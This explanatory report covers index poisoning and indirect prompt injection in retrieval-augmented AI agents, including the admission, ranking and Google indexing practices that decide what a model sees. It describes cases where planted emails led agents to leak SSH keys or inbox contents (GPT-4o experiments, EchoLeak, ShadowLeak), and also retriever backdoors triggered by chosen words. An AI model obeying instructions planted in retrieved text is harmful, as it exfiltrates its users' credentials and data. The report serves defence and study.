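# Index poisoning in retrieval-augmented AI agents: how unvetted documents enter an index and how ranking decides whether a model sees them

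## What index poisoning is

Index poisoning is the corruption of a search index that an AI system relies on. Someone puts a misleading document where the index will take it in, a later search returns it, and a language model (software that writes text in response to text, such as the model behind ChatGPT) uses it as evidence. Researchers also call this corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or the user's question.

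In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a retrieval store, meaning a collection of documents and its index, and gives a language model the best matches along with the question. Without retrieval, the model answers from its training, which stops at some date and rarely includes a company's internal papers. In many deployments the store is a fixed collection with known sources and limited write access, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Other deployments draw on mailboxes, shared drives or the open web. An agent is a language model that can search, read and take actions through tools, such as sending email or filling in a form. It may search several times for one request and then act on what it found.

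### A question about travel expenses

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for the travel reimbursement rules. The store holds the approved policy, which requires receipts within 30 days, and an unreviewed note that gives the limit as 90 days. A colleague may have written the note in good faith from memory, or someone may have planted it. If the index keeps only the words of each document, nothing in it shows which happened.

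Before indexing, most systems cut long documents into chunks, passages short enough for a model to read several at once. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry in a public evaluation of retrieval systems, split about 563 million documents into about 922 million chunks for its research agents to search. Chunking affects vetting because search returns a chunk without the rest of its document. If a report has a "draft" stamp on its cover page, a paragraph from page nine will appear without it unless the system copies the stamp into that chunk.

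In the example each document is a single short chunk, and a page about parking makes up the third.

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| D1, approved policy | travel reimbursement needs receipts within 30 days |
| D2, unreviewed note | travel reimbursement allowed within 90 days |
| D3, parking page | parking permits expire after 30 days |

Words in such a collection are usually found with an inverted index, which maps each word to the documents that contain it. A word's entry is called its posting list. Posting lists usually include counts, but here every count is one, so the whole index fits in a small table.

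| Word | Posting list |
|---|---|
| travel | D1, D2 |
| reimbursement | D1, D2 |
| needs | D1 |
| receipts | D1 |
| within | D1, D2 |
| 30 | D1, D3 |
| days | D1, D2, D3 |
| allowed | D2 |
| 90 | D2 |
| parking | D3 |
| permits | D3 |
| expire | D3 |
| after | D3 |

For the query "travel reimbursement rules", the system fetches the lists for "travel" and "reimbursement" and finds D1 and D2 in both. "Rules" has no list. The structure is fast because the system can rule out the parking page without opening it. In a real collection, the lists differ enormously in length. In the index of Shakespeare's plays that the textbook *Information Retrieval* (2010) uses as its example, "tempest" has 49 entries and "the" has 28,317.

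The policy and the note each match two query words, once each. A search engine would rank one above the other with a scoring formula, most often BM25, which works from the query words a document contains, not from whether anyone approved it.

Word matching fails when the employee asks about "getting money back for a train ticket", because the phrase shares no words with the policy. Embeddings address this by representing each text as a list of numbers, or vector. A trained model computes the vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar ones. The system computes a vector for the question and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to it. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

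Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers (256 in the RMIT system), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (1, 0), the policy (0.80, 0.60), the note (0.96, 0.28) and the parking page (0.28, 0.96). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity equals the dot product. The note ranks first with 0.96, followed by the policy with 0.80 and the parking page with 0.28. These vectors are invented, but real ones could produce the same order because cosine similarity measures how closely a document resembles the question, not whether it is true.

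The model then receives only the k highest-ranked documents, called the top-k. With k = 1, the assistant would answer from the note alone. With k = 2, it would see both limits and have to choose one or report the conflict. Several experiments below use k = 5.

### From admission to harm

Three things must all happen before the note does any harm. The store has to admit it, a search for a question that somebody really asks has to return it, and it has to change what the model answers or does. As a probability:

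P(harm) = P(admitted) × P(retrieved, given admission) × P(answer or action changes, given retrieval)

Measuring one factor gives an upper limit on the product but reveals little about the other two factors. Published figures for "attack success" often cover different stages of this chain, so the first thing to check is which factors a figure includes. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately measure only as far as retrieval in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, while Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, require that a planted text both reach the model and produce the attacker's answer.

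Many documents that enter an index are never retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added malicious instructions to 11 standard test collections covering fields such as news, finance and science. When they did not tailor the text to a question, natural queries never retrieved it, whatever the size of the collection, because legitimate documents were always closer to the question. But when they tailored a single document to a target question, retrieval came close to 100% across the 11 collections and eight embedding models. The travel note needs no tailoring because it is already about the subject of the question.

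A model that retrieves a poisoned document may or may not follow the instructions in it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 planted pages that carried instructions and had all reached the top five results. The results were given to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which had to check scientific claims. No answer clearly carried out the planted instruction, though four cases in each test condition were too ambiguous to judge. The researchers fixed their scoring rule only after looking at preliminary labels, and the models could only write a short answer, so the result is not evidence that larger models or agents would be safe. Chang and colleagues found the opposite in a different setting, where the user asked only for a summary of emails on a common topic. One poisoned email among many legitimate ones led GPT-4o, a 2024 model working within a group of agents,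 to send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) in more than 80% of trials.

False facts, too, are retrieved more often than they change the answer. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) built a question-answering system on official British building guidance and planted wrong values for such things as stair widths. With one planted passage per question, every answer cited that passage, but the wrong value replaced the right one in only 16% of answers in one half of the test and 11% in the other. The right value was missing from 40% and 34% of answers, though some of those failures would have occurred without the attack, since the system answered 90% and 84% of the questions correctly on a clean index.

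Raising the number of planted passages to five increased replacement to 22% and 27%. Retrieval is unlikely to explain the rise, because it was complete from the start. The planted passages' share of the references in an answer, however, grew from about 22% to 42%. The last factor therefore depends on the other documents in the top-k as well as on the planted one.

How often a planted passage changes the answer also depends on the model and on what counts as a changed answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested 100 questions from each of two public question sets, with one planted passage per question. Llama-3-8B's output contained the false answer for 60 questions in the first set and 64 in the second. When a second model judged whether the output endorsed the false answer, the counts fell to 35 and 42. Word matching gives higher counts because it includes answers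 that mention the false claim only to reject it. By that measure, Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than Llama-3-8B on the first set (57 against 60), and Mistral-7B did worse, at 80. All three are older models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

One of He's experiments resembles the travel example. He planted three fabricated notices, each presented as an official amendment to a real provision, and collected 18 answers. All 18 repeated the false value and described it as current. Most also gave the correct value but labelled it as the earlier rule, so the automatic scoring marked many of them correct. An employee who read "the limit was 30 days and is now 90" might file on day 80 and miss the real deadline, but a test that only looked for "30 days" would mark that answer correct.

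A poisoned document can lead an agent to take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. If an assistant only states the wrong limit, the employee can still check it, but an agent with access to the expenses system might approve a late claim without anyone reading the policy. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, long after someone placed it in the index.

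### Training-data poisoning and prompt injection

Index poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, though people often confuse the two. In training-data poisoning, someone gets text into the data developers use to train a model, which has a lasting effect on the model's learned parameters. Index poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged and, as *TRIS* (2026) notes, requires only access to the collection. The 90-day note can mislead people as soon as the system has indexed it, and it stops misleading them once the store has dropped it and any copies or summaries made from it. Deleting a poisoned training document, by contrast, does not change a model that has already learned from it.

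Index poisoning and training-time poisoning can overlap in the embedding model, which is itself trained. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes attacks that train a retriever to return the attacker's documents when a question contains a chosen trigger. Anyone who builds an index on a downloaded embedding model is exposed to this risk, however carefully they vet their documents.

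Prompt injection is text that works as an instruction to a model, though neither the operator nor the user gave that instruction. The term describes what a text does once the model reads it, while index poisoning describes how a document reached the model. A hostile web page that a user pastes into a chat is prompt injection with no index involved. The travel note, if someone planted it, is index poisoning with no injected instruction. The email in the experiment by Chang and colleagues was both, a combination researchers call indirect prompt injection.

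Researchers define poisoning differently. Dahal and Xiong treat indirect prompt injection as a related but separate threat, while Xu and colleagues classify each attack by the point at which the attacker first intervenes, so they count a planted document that carries commands as poisoning. The second definition is more useful to someone building an index, because they can act when documents are admitted. It also shows an imbalance in the research, since 42 of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues classified begin by corrupting the store before any search takes place, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies work mainly at that point.

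### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted document can carry a false fact or a hidden instruction. Both kinds enter the index and are retrieved in much the same way, but a defender can look for different things in each. A hidden instruction can be detected from its wording, because it directs the model to do something other than answer the question. Human reviewers may miss it, since an attacker can make it invisible on the page while the model still receives it. Software that looks for instruction-like wording is imperfect, and Zhou and colleagues' detector caught about three quarters of the instructions from categories that were not in its training data. Developers can also train models to disregard commands in retrieved text.

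None of that helps with the 90-day note. A model that ignored every command in its sources would still repeat the wrong limit, because its job is to answer from the retrieved documents. The note's sentence is fluent, relevant and no more suspicious than the one in the policy. Readers can't rely on the answer's tone to warn them either. In He's experiment, poisoning cut accuracy by about 22 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly worded answers by only 4. The difference between the note and the policy is in their provenance, the record outside the text of who wrote each document, who approved it and when it last changed. A store that never collected provenance at admission cannot use it later to rank or filter documents.

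## How web search engines decide which pages to index

Strangers publish the pages in a web search engine's index, so the engine can't check who wrote and approved each one, as a company can with its staff's notes. It has to evaluate each page from its content and from what surrounds it on the web. Google's methods are the best documented, partly because its engineers and executives described its crawling and scoring for *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which a federal court ruled in 2024 that the company had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. Many of those descriptions are now public.

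### Finding, fetching and rendering pages

No central registry lists the pages of the web, so Google discovers them with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. According to Google's guide for website owners, the crawlers revisit known pages, follow links from them to new ones, and read sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners submit. A link from a category page can put a new blog post in the queue for crawling, whoever wrote the post. Google doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often, and it doesn't ask publishers for credentials.

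A search engine may not crawl every page it discovers. Google's software determines which sites to crawl, how soon to return to them, and how much of each to download. Site owners can keep crawlers out with a file called robots.txt, and crawlers can't reach pages that require a login. Cost is another constraint. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says that obtaining a list of addresses is not the main expense of a large index. Google's advantage over smaller rivals lies in choosing which pages to crawl and then crawling and indexing them.

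Google decides which pages to index partly from scores it has already computed. The trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported from the court record that quality and popularity signals help determine how often Google crawls a page. Spam scores also help. Gabriel Weinberg, head of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that Google's spam scores would show other companies' crawlers "what sites to prioritize more". A site's reputation can therefore affect how soon a new page is indexed, even before any software has analysed the page's text.

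After fetching a page, Google renders it by opening it in a recent version of Chrome and running its scripts. Many sites use scripts to load their text, and Google might miss that text if it read only the original file. Rendering doesn't separate text by author, so a publisher's article and a stranger's comment below it are parts of one page at the same address.

### Choosing one version among duplicates

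Google groups pages with similar content and selects the one it considers most representative, called the canonical page. Search results may show this page, though Google can serve another version in some cases, such as to someone on a phone. The guide's criterion doesn't require the canonical page to be the original or the most accurate version.

According to an exhibit quoted in the remedies ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), deduplication lets Google cut the 1 trillion links it extracts to the 100 billion it processes for possible indexing, a 90% reduction. On its public site, however, Google says its index contains "hundreds of billions" of pages. An index can't hold more pages than the engine processed for it, so the two figures must come from different dates or count different things, and they can't be combined to calculate what share of pages Google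 indexes.

Deduplication keeps a hundred copies of one false page from filling a hundred places in the results, but it can also discard a correct document, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two documents agree. Suppose the company's previous travel policy was identical to the current one except that it allowed 90 days instead of 30. One common measure of similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. The two policies score 0.75 (six shared words out of eight), while the current policy and the unreviewed note score 0.44 (four out of nine). A system that treated anything above 0.7 as a duplicate would keep the note as a separate document but merge the two policies, and might keep the old one. The 0.7 threshold is only an illustration, since Google's guide gives none. A company can avoid the problem in its own store by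 always keeping the most recently approved version.

### Spam scores, quality scores and tiers

Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, described the next stages in a January 2026 affidavit, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes. Google adds annotations to each crawled page, including signals that identify spam and duplicates, and then builds the index from the annotated pages. Spam here means pages made to attract search traffic while offering visitors little of use.

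The spam score is one of the few parts of Google's record for a page that the court has listed publicly. The list covers:

- an identifier for the page, with a note of any duplicates
- the address that belongs to the identifier
- the time Google first saw the address
- the time Google last crawled it
- the spam score
- a flag for the type of device the page suits

If the approved travel policy and the 90-day note were both public web pages, their records would differ in identifier, address and dates. Both would probably have low spam scores, since neither looks like an attempt to attract traffic. The first-seen time might indicate which came first, but it records when Google found an address, not when someone wrote the text. The court left quality and popularity signals out of its list of what Google stores, so the lack of an author field doesn't prove that Google keeps no information about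 authors.

Quality scores come closer to a judgment of reliability. The fullest public account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a trial exhibit of notes from Kim's call with the team supporting Google's expert witness. The notes equate page quality, which Google calls Q*, with "the notion of trustworthiness". The score is largely static across queries and depends largely on the site. Exceptions include queries that call for technical material when a high-quality site offers only general information.

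One input is PageRank, which the notes describe as a measure of distance from a known good source. A page linked directly from a trusted site is closer than one many links away. James Allan, Google's expert, testified that most of the quality signal comes from the webpage itself, according to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*. His testimony is compatible with Kim's account because Allan contrasts the page with the links pointing to it, while Kim contrasts the site with the query. Neither describes checking a page's statements against evidence.

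Google developed these scores in response to abuse. When engines ranked pages mainly by their words, site owners had a reason to repeat popular search terms. Counting links made this less effective because a page's author couldn't as easily control what other sites linked to, but links could be manipulated too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes how advertisers built content farms, large sites full of useless articles, to exploit a signal that judged a document partly by how many others linked to it. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands on each topic. He started Google's page quality team at about that time, 17 years before the call, to identify authoritative sources. He said people still complain about quality and that AI has made the problem worse.

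Nayak also described a case of clear falsehood, in which Google reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top link for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Google responded by changing its systems to put reliable results first. The page had already passed every check for admission to the index, and in Nayak's account Google corrected the problem through ranking. Google can therefore lower a false page's position without a rule that keeps false pages out of the index.

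Pages that pass these stages go into tiers, which also save time during ranking. According to Reid, Google arranges the index by how often it expects to need the content and how fresh the content has to be, and it recrawls the pages that need to be freshest most often. Neither criterion measures accuracy, but the arrangement can affect how long an error lasts. If someone corrects a page that Google rarely recrawls, the old text may stay in the index until the next crawl.

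Google indexes only a fraction of the pages it crawls. Reid charts that fraction in her affidavit and calls the indexed pages a "curated subset". The selection she describes relies on automated signals of quality, freshness, spam and duplication, not on an editor choosing trustworthy sources. A page may be missing because it was a copy, because its site blocked the crawler, or because Google expected few people to want it. A low acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the indexed pages are accurate.

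### Writing and merging the index

Once an engine has selected its pages, it has to add their words to the inverted index. Google doesn't publish its code for this, but *Static Inverted Indices*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, sets out a standard method for collections too large to fit in memory:

1. The program reads the documents word by word and builds a small inverted index in memory. For each word it finds the matching dictionary entry, or creates one, and adds a posting to the end of that word's list.
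2. When memory is full, the program sorts the words alphabetically and writes them to disk with their lists, as a partial index. It then clears the memory and carries on with the next documents.
3. When it has read everything, it opens all the partial indexes at their first word.
4. It finds the alphabetically earliest word among them and appends that word's posting list to the final index. It then moves the partial index it took the list from on to the next word, and repeats the step until no words remain.

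In the chapter's version, each posting gives a word's position in the whole collection. The same technique works with document numbers, which are easier to follow. Suppose that memory fills up after the travel policy (D1), so that the note (D2) and the parking page (D3) go into a second partial index. Digits sort before letters, so the merge begins like this:

| Word | First partial index | Second partial index | Merged posting list |
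|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | D1 | D3 | D1, D3 |
| 90 | none | D2 | D2 |
| after | none | D3 | D3 |
| allowed | none | D2 | D2 |
| days | D1 | D2, D3 | D1, D2, D3 |

The other eight words, from "expire" to "within", follow in the same way. The result is the 13-word index from the travel example above, now in alphabetical order.

The program compares words only by alphabetical order. It sorts "30" before "90" as text, not as deadlines, and it lists D1 and D2 together under "days" because both documents contain the word. It has no way to give priority to the approved document, because a posting holds a document number, and perhaps counts or positions, but nothing about authors or approval.

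An engine can keep such information in what the textbook calls a document map, a separate table with an entry for each document that holds details such as its address, length and PageRank. Kim likewise defined Google's search index as the titles and bodies of crawled pages, but noted that Google stores some signals in it for convenience. The designer of a company index could add the author, approver and approval date to the document map. The software could then use those fields to reject a document before the merge, or look them up by document number during a search.

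Indexing runs too fast for a human reviewer to keep up, which is a good reason to do such checks before the merge. The textbook's program indexed GOV2, a test collection of 426 gigabytes and about 44 billion words, in 263 minutes on a single pre-2010 computer. That time includes 58 minutes of merging, and the overall rate is about 2.8 million words a second.

To add new pages later, an engine can merge their index into the existing one, just as it merges partial indexes. It can make the pages searchable before the merge, because the index in memory can already answer queries. The textbook counts this as a great advantage for collections that change. However, a review held before the next merge could come too late, since a model might already have retrieved the page.

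### Why filtering for spam is not authentication

Authenticating a document means establishing that it comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it since. A publisher can support this with a digital signature, which is made with a secret key and can be checked by anyone with the matching public key. A spam score measures how closely a page resembles pages made to exploit a search engine. A good spam filter can therefore accept an anonymous page and might reject a clumsy one from a real government office.

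Reid wrote in her affidavit that spammers commonly buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content with spam. The address stays the same, so any score based on the site's past will lag behind the change. Google may detect the new content when it next crawls the page, but it would have to do so from the content itself, since an unchanged address doesn't show that someone else now controls the site. The replaced pages would lack a valid signature from the original publisher, unless the attacker had also stolen the secret key.

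False statements on pages with no sign of spam are even harder to detect. The colleague who wrote the 90-day note from memory wasn't trying to attract traffic, and a careful forger would have no reason to fill a page with advertising. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, 100,000 of the 100 billion pages that Google processes would contain a well-written falsehood, so a filter that removes nearly all spam could still leave plenty of material to mislead a model.

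A signature proves a document's origin but not its accuracy. If the finance department signed a policy with the wrong deadline, the signature would still be valid. It would still let a reader or a program distinguish the department's policy from a colleague's note, which no spam score can do. AI products that search through a web engine benefit from its spam filtering, but a page's presence in the results doesn't prove who wrote it.

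### The dispute over disclosing spam scores

The September 2025 remedies ruling requires Google to give qualifying competitors the page data listed above, including spam scores. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that rivals could use the scores to avoid crawling worthless pages and so build competitive indexes faster. The court limited each competitor to a single snapshot, although the plaintiffs wanted periodic updates, and did not require Google to share its quality and popularity signals.

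Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal. Reid wrote in her affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" because spammers who learn how a signal works can design around it. The data would go to competitors, not the public, so her argument relies on a leak or a breach, which she considered realistic given the data's value. Spammers who obtained the scores could also identify sites that Google considers low-risk and buy or hack them.

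Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, answered these points in a brief opposing the suspension. It argued that a single disclosure of old spam scores would give spammers no permanent guide to avoiding detection, because Google continuously updates the scores as spammers change their methods and its detection improves. It added that obscurity doesn't make information a trade secret, since the law requires the information to give its owner an economic advantage over others. It also noted that, as safeguards, the judgment requires competitors to meet security standards and accept regular audits.

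The court had already strengthened those safeguards at Google's request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December with the final judgment, requires competitors to requalify every year. The plaintiffs had called this unnecessary red tape and preferred audits. Judge Amit Mehta replied that audits examine past conduct, and that by the time someone has a reason to start one, the damage has probably occurred.

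Public Knowledge's point about snapshots answers Reid's concern about evading detection better than the one about hacking. If Google keeps changing how it detects spam, old scores will soon do little to help spammers evade it. They could stay useful for longer to someone choosing a site to hack, because a well-run site with a low score in January probably still has one in June. It is less clear how much the scores would add, since spammers can already guess that an established newspaper or university has a good reputation. Neither side's filing measures how much spam a leak would cause.

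Reid argues that a spam score loses its value once outsiders know how it works. Revealing how a digital signature works doesn't make it easier to forge, as long as the key stays secret. A company that guards its own retrieval store with a spam-style classifier has to keep the classifier's workings secret and expect to update it. If it instead admits only documents signed by a named department, it can publish that rule.

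On May 7, 2026, Judge Mehta refused to suspend the order but left Google free to ask again. He agreed with the plaintiffs that the request was premature because data sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gains access. The licence terms, security safeguards and list of qualifying competitors were unsettled when Mehta ruled, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Both sides have since asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported.

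## How documents enter the store an agent searches

Google fills its index mainly by crawling, so one set of automatic checks covers almost every page. A company's retrieval store usually takes in documents from several places, each with a different group of people who can write to it, and some of those people don't work for the company.

### The routes in

The table gives typical arrangements, though companies differ.

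| Route | Who can usually write to it | Who can usually read it | Usual check before indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Any user, sometimes suppliers | Everyone who uses the store | Malware scan, file type and size |
| Shared drives and wikis | Most employees and invited guests | The same people, folder by folder | A login |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The recipient | Spam and malware filters |
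| Support tickets | Anyone who fills in the form | Support staff | Spam filter, perhaps a customer account |
| Scheduled crawls of chosen sites | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Everyone who uses the store | One decision to add the site |
| Live web search | Anyone with a website | Everyone | The search engine's spam filtering |
| Notes the agent saves for itself | The agent, from whatever it has read | The agent, in later conversations | Often none |

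None of these checks would stop the 90-day travel note. A malware scan detects harmful code, a spam filter detects unwanted mail, and a login shows only that the writer has an account.

A scheduled crawl adds new pages without review, even when someone chose the sites, because that person judged each site only as it was on one day. The site's owner may not have written those pages either. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, worked out who had placed 12,075 injected instructions on public web pages. Site operators placed 80.6% of them. Outside contributors to a platform, such as people posting job advertisements, placed 17.6%, and the remaining 1.8% came from users' comments and similar posts.

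Many assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or facts from an earlier task, and search them later. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that an assistant may recall a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. Saving a note can also erase the source of its information. If an agent reads the 90-day limit on a wiki and saves it as a fact about travel claims, the agent becomes the note's author, and nothing connects the note to the wiki unless the system also records the source.

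### Permission to read and permission to write

Company assistants commonly retrieve only documents that the person asking has permission to read. This keeps the salary file out of an intern's search results, but the system does not check the rights of whoever wrote a document.

Only one person can read an employee's inbox, but anyone who has the address can add to it. Thousands of people may be able to read the company's policy page, while only three can edit it. A designer who treated documents with restricted read access as more reliable would wrongly trust the inbox over the policy page.

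The designer therefore has to record write access separately, and record the widest access that applies. If 400 employees can edit a wiki page, the store should treat the page as if any of them might have written it, even if the finance department wrote the first version.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed the danger of letting an agent search an inbox that anyone can email. They found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which could search a user's email and files. An outsider could email instructions to an employee, and if Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a work question, it would send internal data to the outsider.

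The public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. In the copy of that entry held by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the same score. The U.S. National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 because its analysts, unlike Microsoft, did not judge that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component and make limited changes to data. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and the victim doesn't have to click anything.

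*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that ordinary mail filters would deliver such a message, since it contained only text and no malicious attachment. The message also got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on June 11.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, though it had no known victims. Three days after publication, the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA marked the entry "Exploitation: none". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an outsider's email could lead it to disclose the inbox's contents. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there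 is no evidence of a public campaign against users. Both cases were demonstrated on working products. They show that attackers could reach two widely used assistants through email, but not how often they have done so.

### How these stores differ from a web engine

A person using a search engine, an agent searching a company store, and an agent searching the web all rely on ranked results, but they have different protections.

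| | Person using a web engine | Agent using a company store | Agent using web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of index | Hundreds of billions of pages, in Google's case | Often thousands to millions of documents | Depends on the search provider |
| Spam filtering | Before indexing and during ranking | Often none beyond mail filters | Depends on the search provider |
| Link and click signals | Plentiful | Few links between documents, few clicks | Plentiful at a large engine, though the agent's version may use fewer |
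| Results read | A few that the person picks from a list | All of the top-k, for example five | Often all of the first ten |
| Does a person see the source before anyone acts on it? | Yes | Often not | Often not |

The size of a store affects how much ranking can help. On the open web, a false page about a common subject competes with thousands of others for ten places. The company in the travel example has only two documents on reimbursement, so with k = 5 the model receives both, however they are ranked. The company's only protection against the note is to reject it, label it or filter it out. Larger stores have the same problem with any subject that few documents cover.

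A small store also lacks the evidence that web search engines get from other people's links and clicks. Internal documents seldom link to one another, so there is little data for a score like PageRank. There are also few clicks, and when an agent reads every result, its behavior doesn't indicate which one looked trustworthy.

Search engine users see a site's name and address before they rely on the page, but people using an assistant may see the source only afterwards. Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind executive, testified that the Gemini app often adds links to its answers, according to a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit. Links let a reader check an answer, but they come too late if an agent has already used it to approve an expense claim.

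### AI products that borrow a web engine's index

An index of the whole web is expensive to build, so many AI products send their queries to another company's index. In its September 2025 remedies ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described several such arrangements. Microsoft's Copilot sends some queries to Bing, and Google agreed to supply search results to Meta. OpenAI sought a similar partnership with Google, which declined. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that quality problems with outside search providers had led OpenAI to build its own index.

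The search results a model receives may differ from those a person would see. Google supplies its Gemini models through FastSearch, which ranks pages using a set of signals called RankEmbed and returns a shortened list. Elizabeth Reid testified that FastSearch is faster than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, and that its results are lower in quality. She also agreed that the Gemini app relies on only a subset of Google Search's ranking.

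Gemini should therefore benefit from the spam filtering Google does before indexing, but less from Google's ranking. That could matter, because Google dealt with the Holocaust denial page described earlier by changing its ranking. The court's summary of Reid's testimony doesn't include a figure for the difference in quality, and her evidence dates from 2025. A shorter list might leave out some bad pages as well as good ones.

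Other companies can use FastSearch through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. They receive information from the results but not the ranked results themselves, which Google withholds to protect its intellectual property. Without the ranked list, a customer would have less information for rejecting anonymous sources or ranking them lower.

The contents of the index matter more for uncommon queries. Few pages answer them, so a planted page has fewer good pages to outrank. Turley testified that OpenAI believed slightly more than half of what people wanted from ChatGPT depended on such queries.

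Gemini reads Google's stored copies of pages rather than fetching them live, according to Google's Gary Illyes, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* (2025). Corrections to a page therefore reach Gemini only after Google's next crawl. Illyes added that a site can opt out of this use through a crawler setting called Google-Extended. When careful publishers opt out, the model has fewer good pages to draw on, and someone who plants a page has no reason to opt out.

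The model an agent runs on doesn't always determine which index the agent searches. Google, for example, offers developers web search from an outside firm, Parallel Web Systems, for agents that run on Gemini (*Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). Anyone assessing such an agent has to find out which index it searches and what the search provider filters out.

### Hostile pages on the live web

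Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions for AI systems. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, many of them defensive. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to detect bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Human visitors would have missed most of the injections, since 87% were in places a browser doesn't display or in text that the page concealed. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection at that time.

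Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that most of what it found was unsophisticated. Many pages contained pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could have started from a very small base.

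The number of injections found depends heavily on the unit of counting. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are technical lines that a server sends with a page, and browsers don't display them. Andrews found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had found more than 5,400 header injections in their Common Crawl sample, partly because they counted each page separately, even when one site sent the same line with thousands of pages. They also treated every header that matched one of their phrases as an injection. Signals Corps, the security company that published the scan, also checked llms.txt files, which site owners use to give guidance to AI systems. It found two injection attempts across 113,457 sites.

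Some pages belong to real frauds. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military glasses" and contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a deployed ad checker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Neither finding proves that an agent obeyed the hidden text.

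In controlled trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages containing injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The HTML rate is misleadingly low because about a fifth of those trials ended in an error, mostly where the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools, so the trials don't measure what a full agent would do.

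The plain-text result matters for web indexing because many systems strip out the HTML before they split a page into chunks, which leaves hidden text looking like any other sentence. An indexer can avoid this by rendering the page, as Google does, and keeping only the text a visitor would see.

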